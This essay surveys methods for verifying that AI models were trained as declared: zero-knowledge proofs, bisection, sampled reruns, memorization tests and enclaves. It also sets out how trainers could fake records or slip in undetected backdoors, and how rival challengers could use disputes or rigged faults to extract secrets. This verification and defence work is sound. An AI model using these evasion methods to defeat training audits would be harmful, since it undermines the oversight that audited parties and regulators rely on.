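A proof that hides the weights can still reveal the network's design. The challenger needs the list of equations to check the proof, and in most systems that list follows the network layer by layer. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that for the convolutional networks used on images, the list reveals the number and order of the layers, their connections and the size of their filters. The paper presents a way to commit to the architecture as well as the weights, and to prove that the committed design is valid. On VGG16, a well-known image network, proving with the architecture hidden was only 30% slower than with the best method that revealed it.

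Writing out an equation for every number takes too much memory for larger networks. In *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) instead describe the network by how its matrices fit together, so the description grows with the number of matrices rather than the number of entries in them. They expect the method to work for networks of up to a billion weights.

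Both methods prove the calculations of a trained network, not a training step. But they suggest that hiding the architecture adds little overhead to a proof, so a trainer has no strong technical reason to accept a system that reveals it.

### The best results so far

Training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it takes a long time, carries its state from one step to the next and often involves randomness, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field. Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves complete training steps, including the backward pass. It needs 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10.1 million weights, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

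*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached models about a thousand times larger by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for a batch of one example. Generating the proof on one A100 GPU took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds.

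Liao and colleagues put the slowdown at about three orders of magnitude, but their figures for the 3-billion-weight model imply a smaller one. The step alone took 0.89 seconds, and the proof took about 140 times as long, or about 310 times with the commitments. But a batch of one example probably leaves much of the GPU idle, so the slowdown relative to an efficient training run would be larger.

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well a finished checkpoint predicts text, instead of proving the training steps. The trainer commits to the checkpoint before the challenger chooses the texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, the proof would take an estimated 131 seconds, based on adding up separate benchmarks of the main operators on synthetic numbers. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half hour,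 but the trainer does this only once.

Such a proof would help a customer who suspects that a cloud service cut a run short, since a half-trained model predicts text worse. It could not show that the service added no data of its own. The trainer also has to agree to a public architecture and be careful about which questions it answers, because an unusually low error on one document suggests that the model trained on it. A rival who can choose the texts could use the check to test whether particular documents were in the training data.

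### Narrowing the dispute before proving

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) settles disputes about a model's answers by bisection, narrowing each dispute to a single processor instruction that a program on a blockchain can run. This takes little computation, but challengers need the whole model. *opp/ai* (So, Conway and colleagues, 2024) combines bisection with zero-knowledge proofs by splitting the model into parts. The owner keeps some parts secret and proves that their calculations are correct. The owner publishes the other parts, and anyone can dispute their results.

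So and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With one proof system, proving the whole network took 3 minutes 12 seconds and 23 gigabytes of memory. Proving only the first two layers, about 16% of the work, took 36 seconds and 3 gigabytes. Extrapolating to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they estimated that proving one type of attention block, with 0.3% of the weights in the network they examined, would take 394 hours and 180 terabytes of memory.

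The split can also reveal secret weights, and faster proofs would not fix this. Each secret part passes its results to a published part, so outsiders can see the secret part's inputs and outputs. If that part is a single matrix multiplication, they can solve for its weights, just as they could from the activations and result of a disputed operator.

So and colleagues recognise that an attacker could buy enough answers to imitate the secret weights, and suggest raising the price or limiting the number of answers. They estimate the cost of this attack as *cn*(1 − *p*)*x*, where *c* is the price of an answer, *n* the number of answers needed per unit of model size, *p* the share of the model that the owner keeps secret and *x* the size of the model. By this formula, the attack gets cheaper as the owner hides more of the model. This must be a slip, since the attacker has to reconstruct the secret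 share *p*, not the published share 1 − *p*.

The parties to a training dispute could narrow the disagreement first and prove only what remains. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 times as much work as the computation, the lower limit Arun and colleagues gave. A whole step of the 405-billion-weight model takes 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, so proving it would take one chip about 31 years at 400 trillion operations a second. One large matrix product, which multiplies the activations of 8,192 tokens by a matrix of 16,384 by 53,248 weights, takes 1.4 × 10¹³ operations. Proving it would take the same chip about six minutes.

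Real provers are slower than that because they work with large whole numbers instead of the short ones AI chips handle fastest. But the proof for the single product would still be nearly 3 million times smaller than the proof for the whole step. The bisection has to separate the sequences in a batch as well as the operators to get this saving. If the disputed product covered all 16 million tokens, the same calculation would give about eight days.

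Bisection can also continue down to one number in the result, which is the sum of 16,384 products. With the estimates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for real floating-point arithmetic, proving that sum would require about 1.5 million constraints and take about a second and a half on one GPU.

The proof must also show that the hidden inputs match the commitments, which can take longer than proving the arithmetic. On the same estimates, one GPU would need about 57 hours to prove the SHA-256 hash of the example matrix, which takes up 1.7 gigabytes in BF16. The trainer can avoid this by building a Merkle tree over the matrix's columns, so that the proof covers only the column it needs. The trainer can also use Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, which needs about 75 constraints per hashing operation, compared with 7,500 for SHA-256. Both choices have to be made before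 training starts.

Bisection still needs a second record. Two machines in the trainer's building could rerun the interval to produce the records. A proof could then settle the last disagreement without revealing the disputed tensors to any outside device. The challenger would learn only the salted hashes and the position of the disputed operator.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also check training in small pieces, but they use enclaves because they considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow. A cloud service that fine-tunes a model records hashes at the edges of blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The customer later picks random blocks for an enclave to recalculate. This requires no second record, and each enclave needs only the weights of a few layers. However, the check accepts small rounding differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

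### A plan for proving frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published the most complete plan for a large model in June 2026. It hides the architecture and checks the GPUs' own arithmetic. An auditor takes the challenger's part:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes H(H(*A*) ∥ R(*D*) ∥ R(*W*₀)), where H is a hash, R a Merkle root and ∥ joins values together. *D* is the dataset and *W*₀ the initial weights. *A* is a private description that lists every operation and its dimensions, the order of additions, the optimizer, the random seeds and the way the machines exchange data.
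2. The challenger picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them from the initial weights and proves that it followed the description. It cannot prepare a fake result because it doesn't know the examples in advance.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the roots in a chain. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it hard to invent a record of a run that never happened.
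4. When the chain is complete, the challenger signs its last link and reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and array entries to check.
5. The trainer reruns the chosen steps on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate values into a public checking program. The program compares them with the published roots and recalculates the chosen entries. A proof system then turns this check into a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

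The checking program is the same for every model and reads the private description as a hidden input, so the program itself doesn't reveal the architecture. It accepts only operations from a fixed list, which rules out training code that loads a stored result. It can also carry a running total of the computing used from one proof to the next. A trainer could promise to stay under a limit, and each proof would show that the total was still below it.

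To check real GPU arithmetic, the program splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits. It needs about 90 constraints to check one multiplication and addition, including the rounding. For functions of a single BF16 number, a table of 65,536 entries covers every input. Rounding breaks the random-vector test, so the program instead recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰.

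Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model. Only part of this rests on measurements:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from exact arithmetic | 1.6% to 8.2%, rising with the length of the text sequences | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated for an improved program; a test version added 1.6% to 3.3% |
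| Constraints per multiplication and addition | About 90, possibly 50 to 150 | Estimated |
| Prover speed | 1 million constraints per second per GPU | Assumed from general-purpose provers |
| Sampled proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Calculated from the two rows above |
| All proofs for a run of 100,000 steps | About $326,000 | Calculated for ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks |

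The measurements also leave out a common way of training large models, in which the GPUs inside a server share the work of each layer. Making the GPUs' sums exact cut the speed of data exchange by 64% or more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this slowdown.

The total is low because the trainer proves very little. The seven-hour proof covers 2,048 tokens, which 1,024 GPUs could process in about 12 milliseconds, so proving takes roughly 2 million times as long as computing. Baker and colleagues estimated a lower overhead, 500,000-fold, for proofs of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their design's overhead as about five orders of magnitude below that estimate, but they compare the extra work during training, when only a few samples are proved, to the overhead of proving the training itself.

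A real batch would also take more computation to check, because the gradient of a weight is a sum over every token in the batch. If the challenger checked the same number of gradient entries for a batch of 16 million tokens, the proof would grow more than 200-fold and take over two months on the same GPUs. The challenger could sample the tokens as well, but would then catch fewer errors.

The storage estimate is also too low. The plan sets aside 81 terabytes for the weights from the last 100 steps, but an exact rerun needs full checkpoints, which would take about 490 terabytes.

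The plan covers only dense pre-training, in which every token uses all the weights. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The network device also cannot monitor traffic between GPUs in the same server.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass in the GPUs' own arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million weights. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Another problem is matching the recorded network traffic to the arrays it carried. A third problem is hardware faults, since a 405-billion-weight run would probably contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors that look like tampering. They hope for a usable proof of concept in about 36 months,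 compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The 36-month estimate seems optimistic because the plan's central proof does not yet exist.

### What random checks can show

If a share *p* of the steps is false, *n* steps chosen at random for proof will include at least one false step with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with reruns of random segments. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of steps, so a longer run needs no more proofs to be equally likely to catch the same share of cheating.

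Cankaya used this formula to calculate what a daily budget of proofs could show about 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day. Each proof covers one request to a 13-billion-weight model and takes 803 GPU-seconds, the time measured for zkLLM, an earlier proof system.

| GPUs making proofs | Proofs per day | Requests checked | Share of false requests ruled out with 95% confidence if every proof passes |
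|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 in 160 million | More than 2.7% |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1 in 16 million | More than 0.28% |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | More than 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | 1 in 160,000 | More than 0.0028% |

Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, based on how zkLLM's times grew with model size.

Proofs of training steps are far more expensive. If 1% of steps are false, checking 300 steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false step. With the full-step proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, those 300 checks would cost about $4.2 million, even if each covered only 2,048 tokens.

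Some kinds of cheating take far fewer checks to find. If a trainer secretly uses α times as much data as it committed to, only a fraction 1/α of the steps will use committed data, so *Q* checks of the input catch it with probability 1 − α^(−*Q*). Seven checks are enough for a 99% chance of catching a trainer who doubled the data, but 49 are needed if the trainer added only 10%.

Random checks are weakest against small, targeted changes. In a run of 100,000 steps, 1,000 random checks have a 1% chance of including a single false step, and a few such steps may be enough to plant a backdoor. Even a check of the false step can miss the change. If one entry in an array of 33.5 million is wrong, a random sample of 4,605 entries will include it about once in 7,000 attempts. Proofs of random samples therefore suit disputes about the amount of computing or data much better than suspicions of a hidden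 backdoor.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties run a calculation together without any of them seeing the data. To share a weight *w*, the trainer chooses random numbers *u* and *v* and splits it into three shares, *u*, *v* and *w* − *u* − *v*, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. Each share looks random by itself, but together they add up to *w*. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

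In an efficient three-party scheme, each party sends about one number for every entry in the result of a matrix product. For the 405-billion-weight model, the main products in the forward pass have about 20 million entries per token. With 8-byte numbers and a batch of 16 million tokens, each party would send about 2.5 petabytes, which takes more than two days on a 100-gigabit line. The backward pass and functions such as exponentials would add considerably more. Multiparty computation could still be faster than a complete zero-knowledge proof of the same step, but like the proof, it uses whole numbers, so the result would not match a hash from ordinary GPU training. Liao and colleagues note that systems combining multiparty computation with proofs to check training have so far handled only simple models.

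Multiparty computation also requires more trust than a zero-knowledge proof, where the trainer gives nobody any shares to combine. In these fast schemes, each party holds two of the three shares, so any two parties can combine theirs and read everything. If the parties were the trainer, the challenger and a neutral country, the trainer would have to trust the other two never to combine their shares, even years later. Other schemes protect the trainer even if everyone else colludes, but they need much more computing and communication.

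A trainer that reruns its own step already knows every secret in it, so nobody needs to compute on hidden data. Multiparty computation is more useful when both sides have secrets. For example, a challenger might want to search the training data for documents on a confidential list without showing the list to the trainer.

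## How secrecy can hide cheating and disputes can serve spying

The protections described so far can still fail if one side acts in bad faith. A trainer can use confidentiality to get a false record accepted, because outsiders are not allowed to read the code that makes the rerun match the record. A challenger can raise disputes it expects to lose, because each verdict may reveal something about the trainer's methods. Measures against one abuse can also make the other easier, since outsiders who examine hidden code more closely to catch cheating can also learn more from it.

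### What a matching rerun leaves open

A matching hash doesn't show that the submitted code is ordinary training. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with values the trainer calculated beforehand and encoded in the data.

A match also doesn't rule out other records that lead to the same weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call a record faithful if rerunning it gives the claimed result, and unique if the trainer could not have produced a second valid record for the same weights. A faithful record can still mislead. For example, a trainer could train a model in secret and declare its weights to be the random starting point of a new run. Every later step would be genuine, but the record would leave out the secret training.

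If the rerun can read only one batch, the trainer of a large model can't hide a complete set of precomputed weights in it, because the batch is too small. In the 405-billion-weight example, a batch takes up about 64 megabytes, while the state after the step takes up 4.9 terabytes, about 75,000 times as much. A batch could still hide a small change to the weights, since some LoRA adapters take up only 10 megabytes. The starting checkpoint is big enough to hide much more, but it is also the recorded result of the previous step, so the trainer would have to fake that step too.

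### Giving each part of the code a fixed role

Baker and colleagues propose that the machine doing the rerun accept training code only as separate functions with fixed roles. In simplified form, every step *i* must follow two equations:

*g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*f*(*X*ᵢ; *W*ᵢ))

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the batch, *W*ᵢ the weights before the step, *f* the network, *L* the loss function, which measures the network's error, *g*ᵢ the gradient and *u* the optimizer's update rule. The machine runs each function in its own sandbox, isolated from the others, and passes the numbers between them. The update rule receives gradients but never the batch, so it cannot copy weights out of the data. Baker and colleagues would also limit the update rule's code to fewer than 10,000 characters, too few to store a model.

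The gradient function has access to the batch and the weights, so it could return invented numbers. To catch this, the challenger can substitute a routine it knows to be correct and compare the results. Two correct routines may round differently, so the comparison needs a margin. The machine should therefore run the step with the trainer's own routine, which must match the recorded hash exactly, and then check that the known routine gives nearly the same gradient. A routine written to cheat could still alter the gradient by amounts within the margin.

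The network and the loss function remain the least constrained parts of the code. A rigged loss function could pull the weights towards a stored model while the training still looked like gradient descent. Baker and colleagues would therefore focus further inspection on these parts.

The fixed form must also allow honest training methods. The second equation currently excludes AdamW, a very common optimizer, because AdamW shrinks each weight in proportion to its size and *u* does not take the weights as an input. Adding them would solve this. A secret new method may be harder to accommodate, and a trainer who asks for an exception reveals that its method is unusual. The parties should therefore agree on a broad form before either has a particular run to defend.

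### Letting a program inspect the hidden code

An AI model inside the protected setting could check the code for tricks. Baker and colleagues expect this to be easier than finding every backdoor in a program. An ordinary backdoor can stay inactive until a rare input triggers it, but code that fakes a training step has to do so during the rerun, on inputs the inspector already has.

Scher and Thiergart think AI inspectors could be very useful for checking complex claims without exposing secrets, but only if AI technology develops favourably. A trainer with a copy of the inspector could keep rewriting the training code until it passed. If the challenger keeps the inspector secret to prevent this, the trainer cannot tell what the inspector is checking for. A dishonest challenger could then learn whether the trainer uses a particular optimizer by building an inspector that reports "suspicious"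 whenever the code contains it.

Baker and colleagues also suggest storing the programs securely so that better inspectors can examine them later. A trainer who fools the first inspector would still risk being caught later. Storage prolongs the risk of theft, but many algorithmic secrets lose their value within months or a few years.

### Testing the data and checkpoints

In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a way to stop trainers from inventing a second record. The starting weights and the order of the data must both come from a random seed calculated from the dataset itself:

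*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∥ H(*d*₂) ∥ … ∥ H(*d*ₐ) ∥ *r*)

H and ∥ again stand for hashing and joining, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks to run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed. The trainer can no longer declare convenient starting weights or arrange the examples to push the model in a chosen direction. Anyone with the hashes of the examples can check the seed without seeing the text. The method does not suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training.

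Choi and colleagues also found that language models briefly memorize their most recent training text. They measured memorization as the model's average loss on held-out text minus its loss on a training example. This difference usually peaked at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the example, then faded. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

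| False record | What can reveal it | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer skipped some of the declared data | Weak memory of the skipped examples | The test only gives an upper limit on how much is missing, so proof requires a rerun |
| The trainer joined two separate runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of text from before the join | Combinations with other tricks |
| The trainer invented checkpoints between two real ones | No fresh memory of the latest text | Invented checkpoints that the trainer has briefly trained on that text |
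| The trainer added undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, then a rerun | Modest additions in a few places |

The last row shows the most serious gap, because nobody can test whether a model has memorized text they don't know about. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not detect small additions, including those that plant a backdoor.

Later work confirmed this weakness. In *OVIG*, an attacker altered training updates to change a 4-billion-weight model's answers to chosen inputs. The attack succeeded 86% of the time when it had to pass the memory test, the same rate as with no check. This comparison used the memory test alone, whereas Choi and colleagues would also rerun suspicious segments. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar limit for statistics about gradients. When a forger copied a genuine run's gradient statistics, none of their statistical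 detectors could tell the fake from an honest run, and only a rerun exposed it.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also found that the 2023 test could not reliably detect added data. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system running. The system detected harmful amounts of added text almost every time, but the experiment spread the text evenly over the run. If a trainer put it all into ten updates, a 1% replay would miss all ten about 90% of the time. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot imitate or alter a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, which is a lot to assume about a rival state.

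### Finding a recipe with 20 disputes

A challenger that wants to spy needs questions whose answers depend on the trainer's recipe. Suppose it has narrowed the recipe down to 16 possible optimizers, 64 learning rates, 32 batch sizes and 32 data mixtures. That makes 16 × 64 × 32 × 32 = 1,048,576 combinations, or 2²⁰. The challenger gives each one a 20-digit binary code, with four digits for the optimizer, six for the learning rate, and five each for the batch size and data mixture.

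The challenger then raises 20 disputes, one per digit. To find the first digit, it alleges that the trainer used one of the eight optimizers whose codes start with 1. The next three allegations each name a different group of eight, and after four verdicts only one optimizer fits them all. The other 16 disputes identify the remaining settings in the same way. No allegation depends on an earlier verdict, so the challenger can file all 20 on the same day, before anyone notices a pattern.

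The same number of ordinary reruns would reveal nothing about the recipe. If the challenger asks whether step 634,218 gives the recorded hash, an honest trainer gets a match whatever optimizer it used. The challenger could have predicted that answer, so it would learn nothing even from thousands of matches. The best protection is therefore to agree in advance on a short list of questions whose honest answer is the same for every permitted recipe. The steps to be checked should stay unpredictable, though, because a cheating trainer can prepare for known questions.

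Some legitimate questions depend on the recipe, such as whether a run stayed under a computing limit. If the parties fix the limit in the agreement, the challenger learns only whether the run exceeded it, and cannot find the exact figure by changing the threshold from one dispute to the next. The verdict should also omit extra details. If a challenger may submit its own guess at the recipe and learn where the two records first differ, a single answer about a million-step run can reveal almost 20 bits of information.

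### Limits, random draws and penalties

A limit on disputes works best if it counts verdicts instead of reruns. The protected machines can check 300 random steps and report a single verdict, either "all matched" or "not all matched". The limit should also apply to the total number of disputes against each trainer, because four allied challengers who may each raise five a year can raise 20 together. Random reruns should continue outside the limit, since otherwise a trainer could cheat safely once the challengers had used it up.

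Random choice also stops a challenger from steering disputes towards valuable weight matrices and collecting them one by one. But a challenger with evidence against a particular step needs to be able to name it. The agreement could allow this when the rerun releases only a verdict, and require random choice when anyone outside the protected setting will see the data.

The timing of the draw also matters. *OVIG* calculates it from the trainer's commitments and a public random value that appears only after the trainer has published them. Without that value, the trainer could keep making small changes to its commitments until the draw missed the false steps. Nguyen and colleagues warn against revealing a fixed number of draws gradually during the run, because once the last draw is public, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

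Penalties can deter both sides. *OVIG* requires a deposit from the trainer, large enough that the expected loss from cheating exceeds the expected gain. The less often anyone checks, the larger the deposit must be. In the paper's fine-tuning example, checking 1% of the run requires a deposit of about $2,436, while checking 10% requires about $256.

By the same reasoning, a penalty for failed challenges is hard to set. If a recipe is worth $100 million to a rival and takes 20 failed disputes to find, the penalty for each failure would have to exceed $5 million to deter the rival. But an honest challenger who would gain $20 million by exposing a cheat would then raise a dispute only if it thought the chance of cheating was above 20%, and many justified suspicions start out weaker than that. A rival government might readily pay the $5 million, so suspending its right to choose targets for a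 year or two may deter it more than a fine.

### Refusals and missing files

A trainer may refuse to hand over a record because the record is false or because the challenger is asking for too much. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation. The penalty for refusing has to be at least as severe as the penalty for failing the check, or a cheating trainer would refuse whenever a false step was drawn for checking. The presumption should cover only requests that the agreement permits. Otherwise a challenger could demand something no trainer would show, such as the full training code, and win by default.

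A lost checkpoint is a weak excuse if training was deterministic, because the trainer can recompute it from an earlier one. If the last surviving checkpoint is 4,000 steps back, a cluster that takes 6 seconds per step can rebuild the missing one in under seven hours. Lost data is harder to replace, and a trainer may have deleted some for an honest reason, such as a court order. The agreement could require trainers to report losses before each random draw of steps to check, to stop them from inventing a loss after a false step is drawn. It would also need to limit reported losses, since a trainer could claim in advance to have lost the records for all its false steps.

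### Real faults and deliberate ones

Repeating a step on other chips exposes a hardware fault in the rerun, but if the fault happened during the original training, every correct rerun will disagree with the record. Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found roughly one to thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, Meta's 405-billion-weight run, which took about 31 million GPU-hours, would have had fewer than one such error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a much higher estimate of 100 to 1,000, which may include calculation errors as well as memory errors.

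If the higher estimate is right, many honest trainers would fail a rule that allows no mismatches. In a run of 100,000 steps, 100 to 1,000 faults would spoil 0.1% to 1% of the steps. A check of 300 random steps would find at least one mismatch in an honest run 26% to 95% of the time. Checks that accept small rounding differences also produce false alarms. Before *OVIG* tripled its margin, it wrongly rejected up to 0.43% of honest intervals. At that rate, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 73% of the time.

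An allowance for faults solves this but makes it easier for cheaters to pass. If faults spoil 0.1% of the steps and the agreement tolerates three mismatches in 300 checks, an honest trainer almost never fails. But a trainer who fabricated 1% of the steps would pass about 65% of the time. Raising the number of checks to about 775, while still tolerating only three mismatches, restores the 95% chance of catching that trainer, and an honest one would still fail less than 1% of the time. Even a tolerated mismatch should lead to a closer look.

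The machines that do the check can also be rigged to leak one bit by failing, which is why Cankaya would limit the number of faults in the auditing environment. A rigged machine supplied by the challenger could read the trainer's settings and crash if a certain digit is 1. The challenger, outside the environment, would learn the digit just from seeing that no result had arrived.

Even a small allowance for faults can leak more than one bit per fault, because which jobs fail also carries information. With 100 separate jobs and at most two faults, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 possible patterns of failure, enough to carry 12 bits. If the environment finishes all 100 jobs, repeats any that failed and releases one result at a fixed time, the challenger sees only "match", "no match" or "fault", which can carry less than two bits.

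A spy can gain more from the investigation that follows a fault than from the fault itself. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would start by asking for clarification and checking the suspicious area more intensively. If necessary, the parties could let the tests release more information or let people inspect the records directly, starting with the trainer's own staff and possibly ending with the challenger reading the code. A challenger that can cause faults at will could use them to push an investigation towards that last step. The parties should therefore first repeat the work on replacement machines and keep the faulty machine in the trainer's building.
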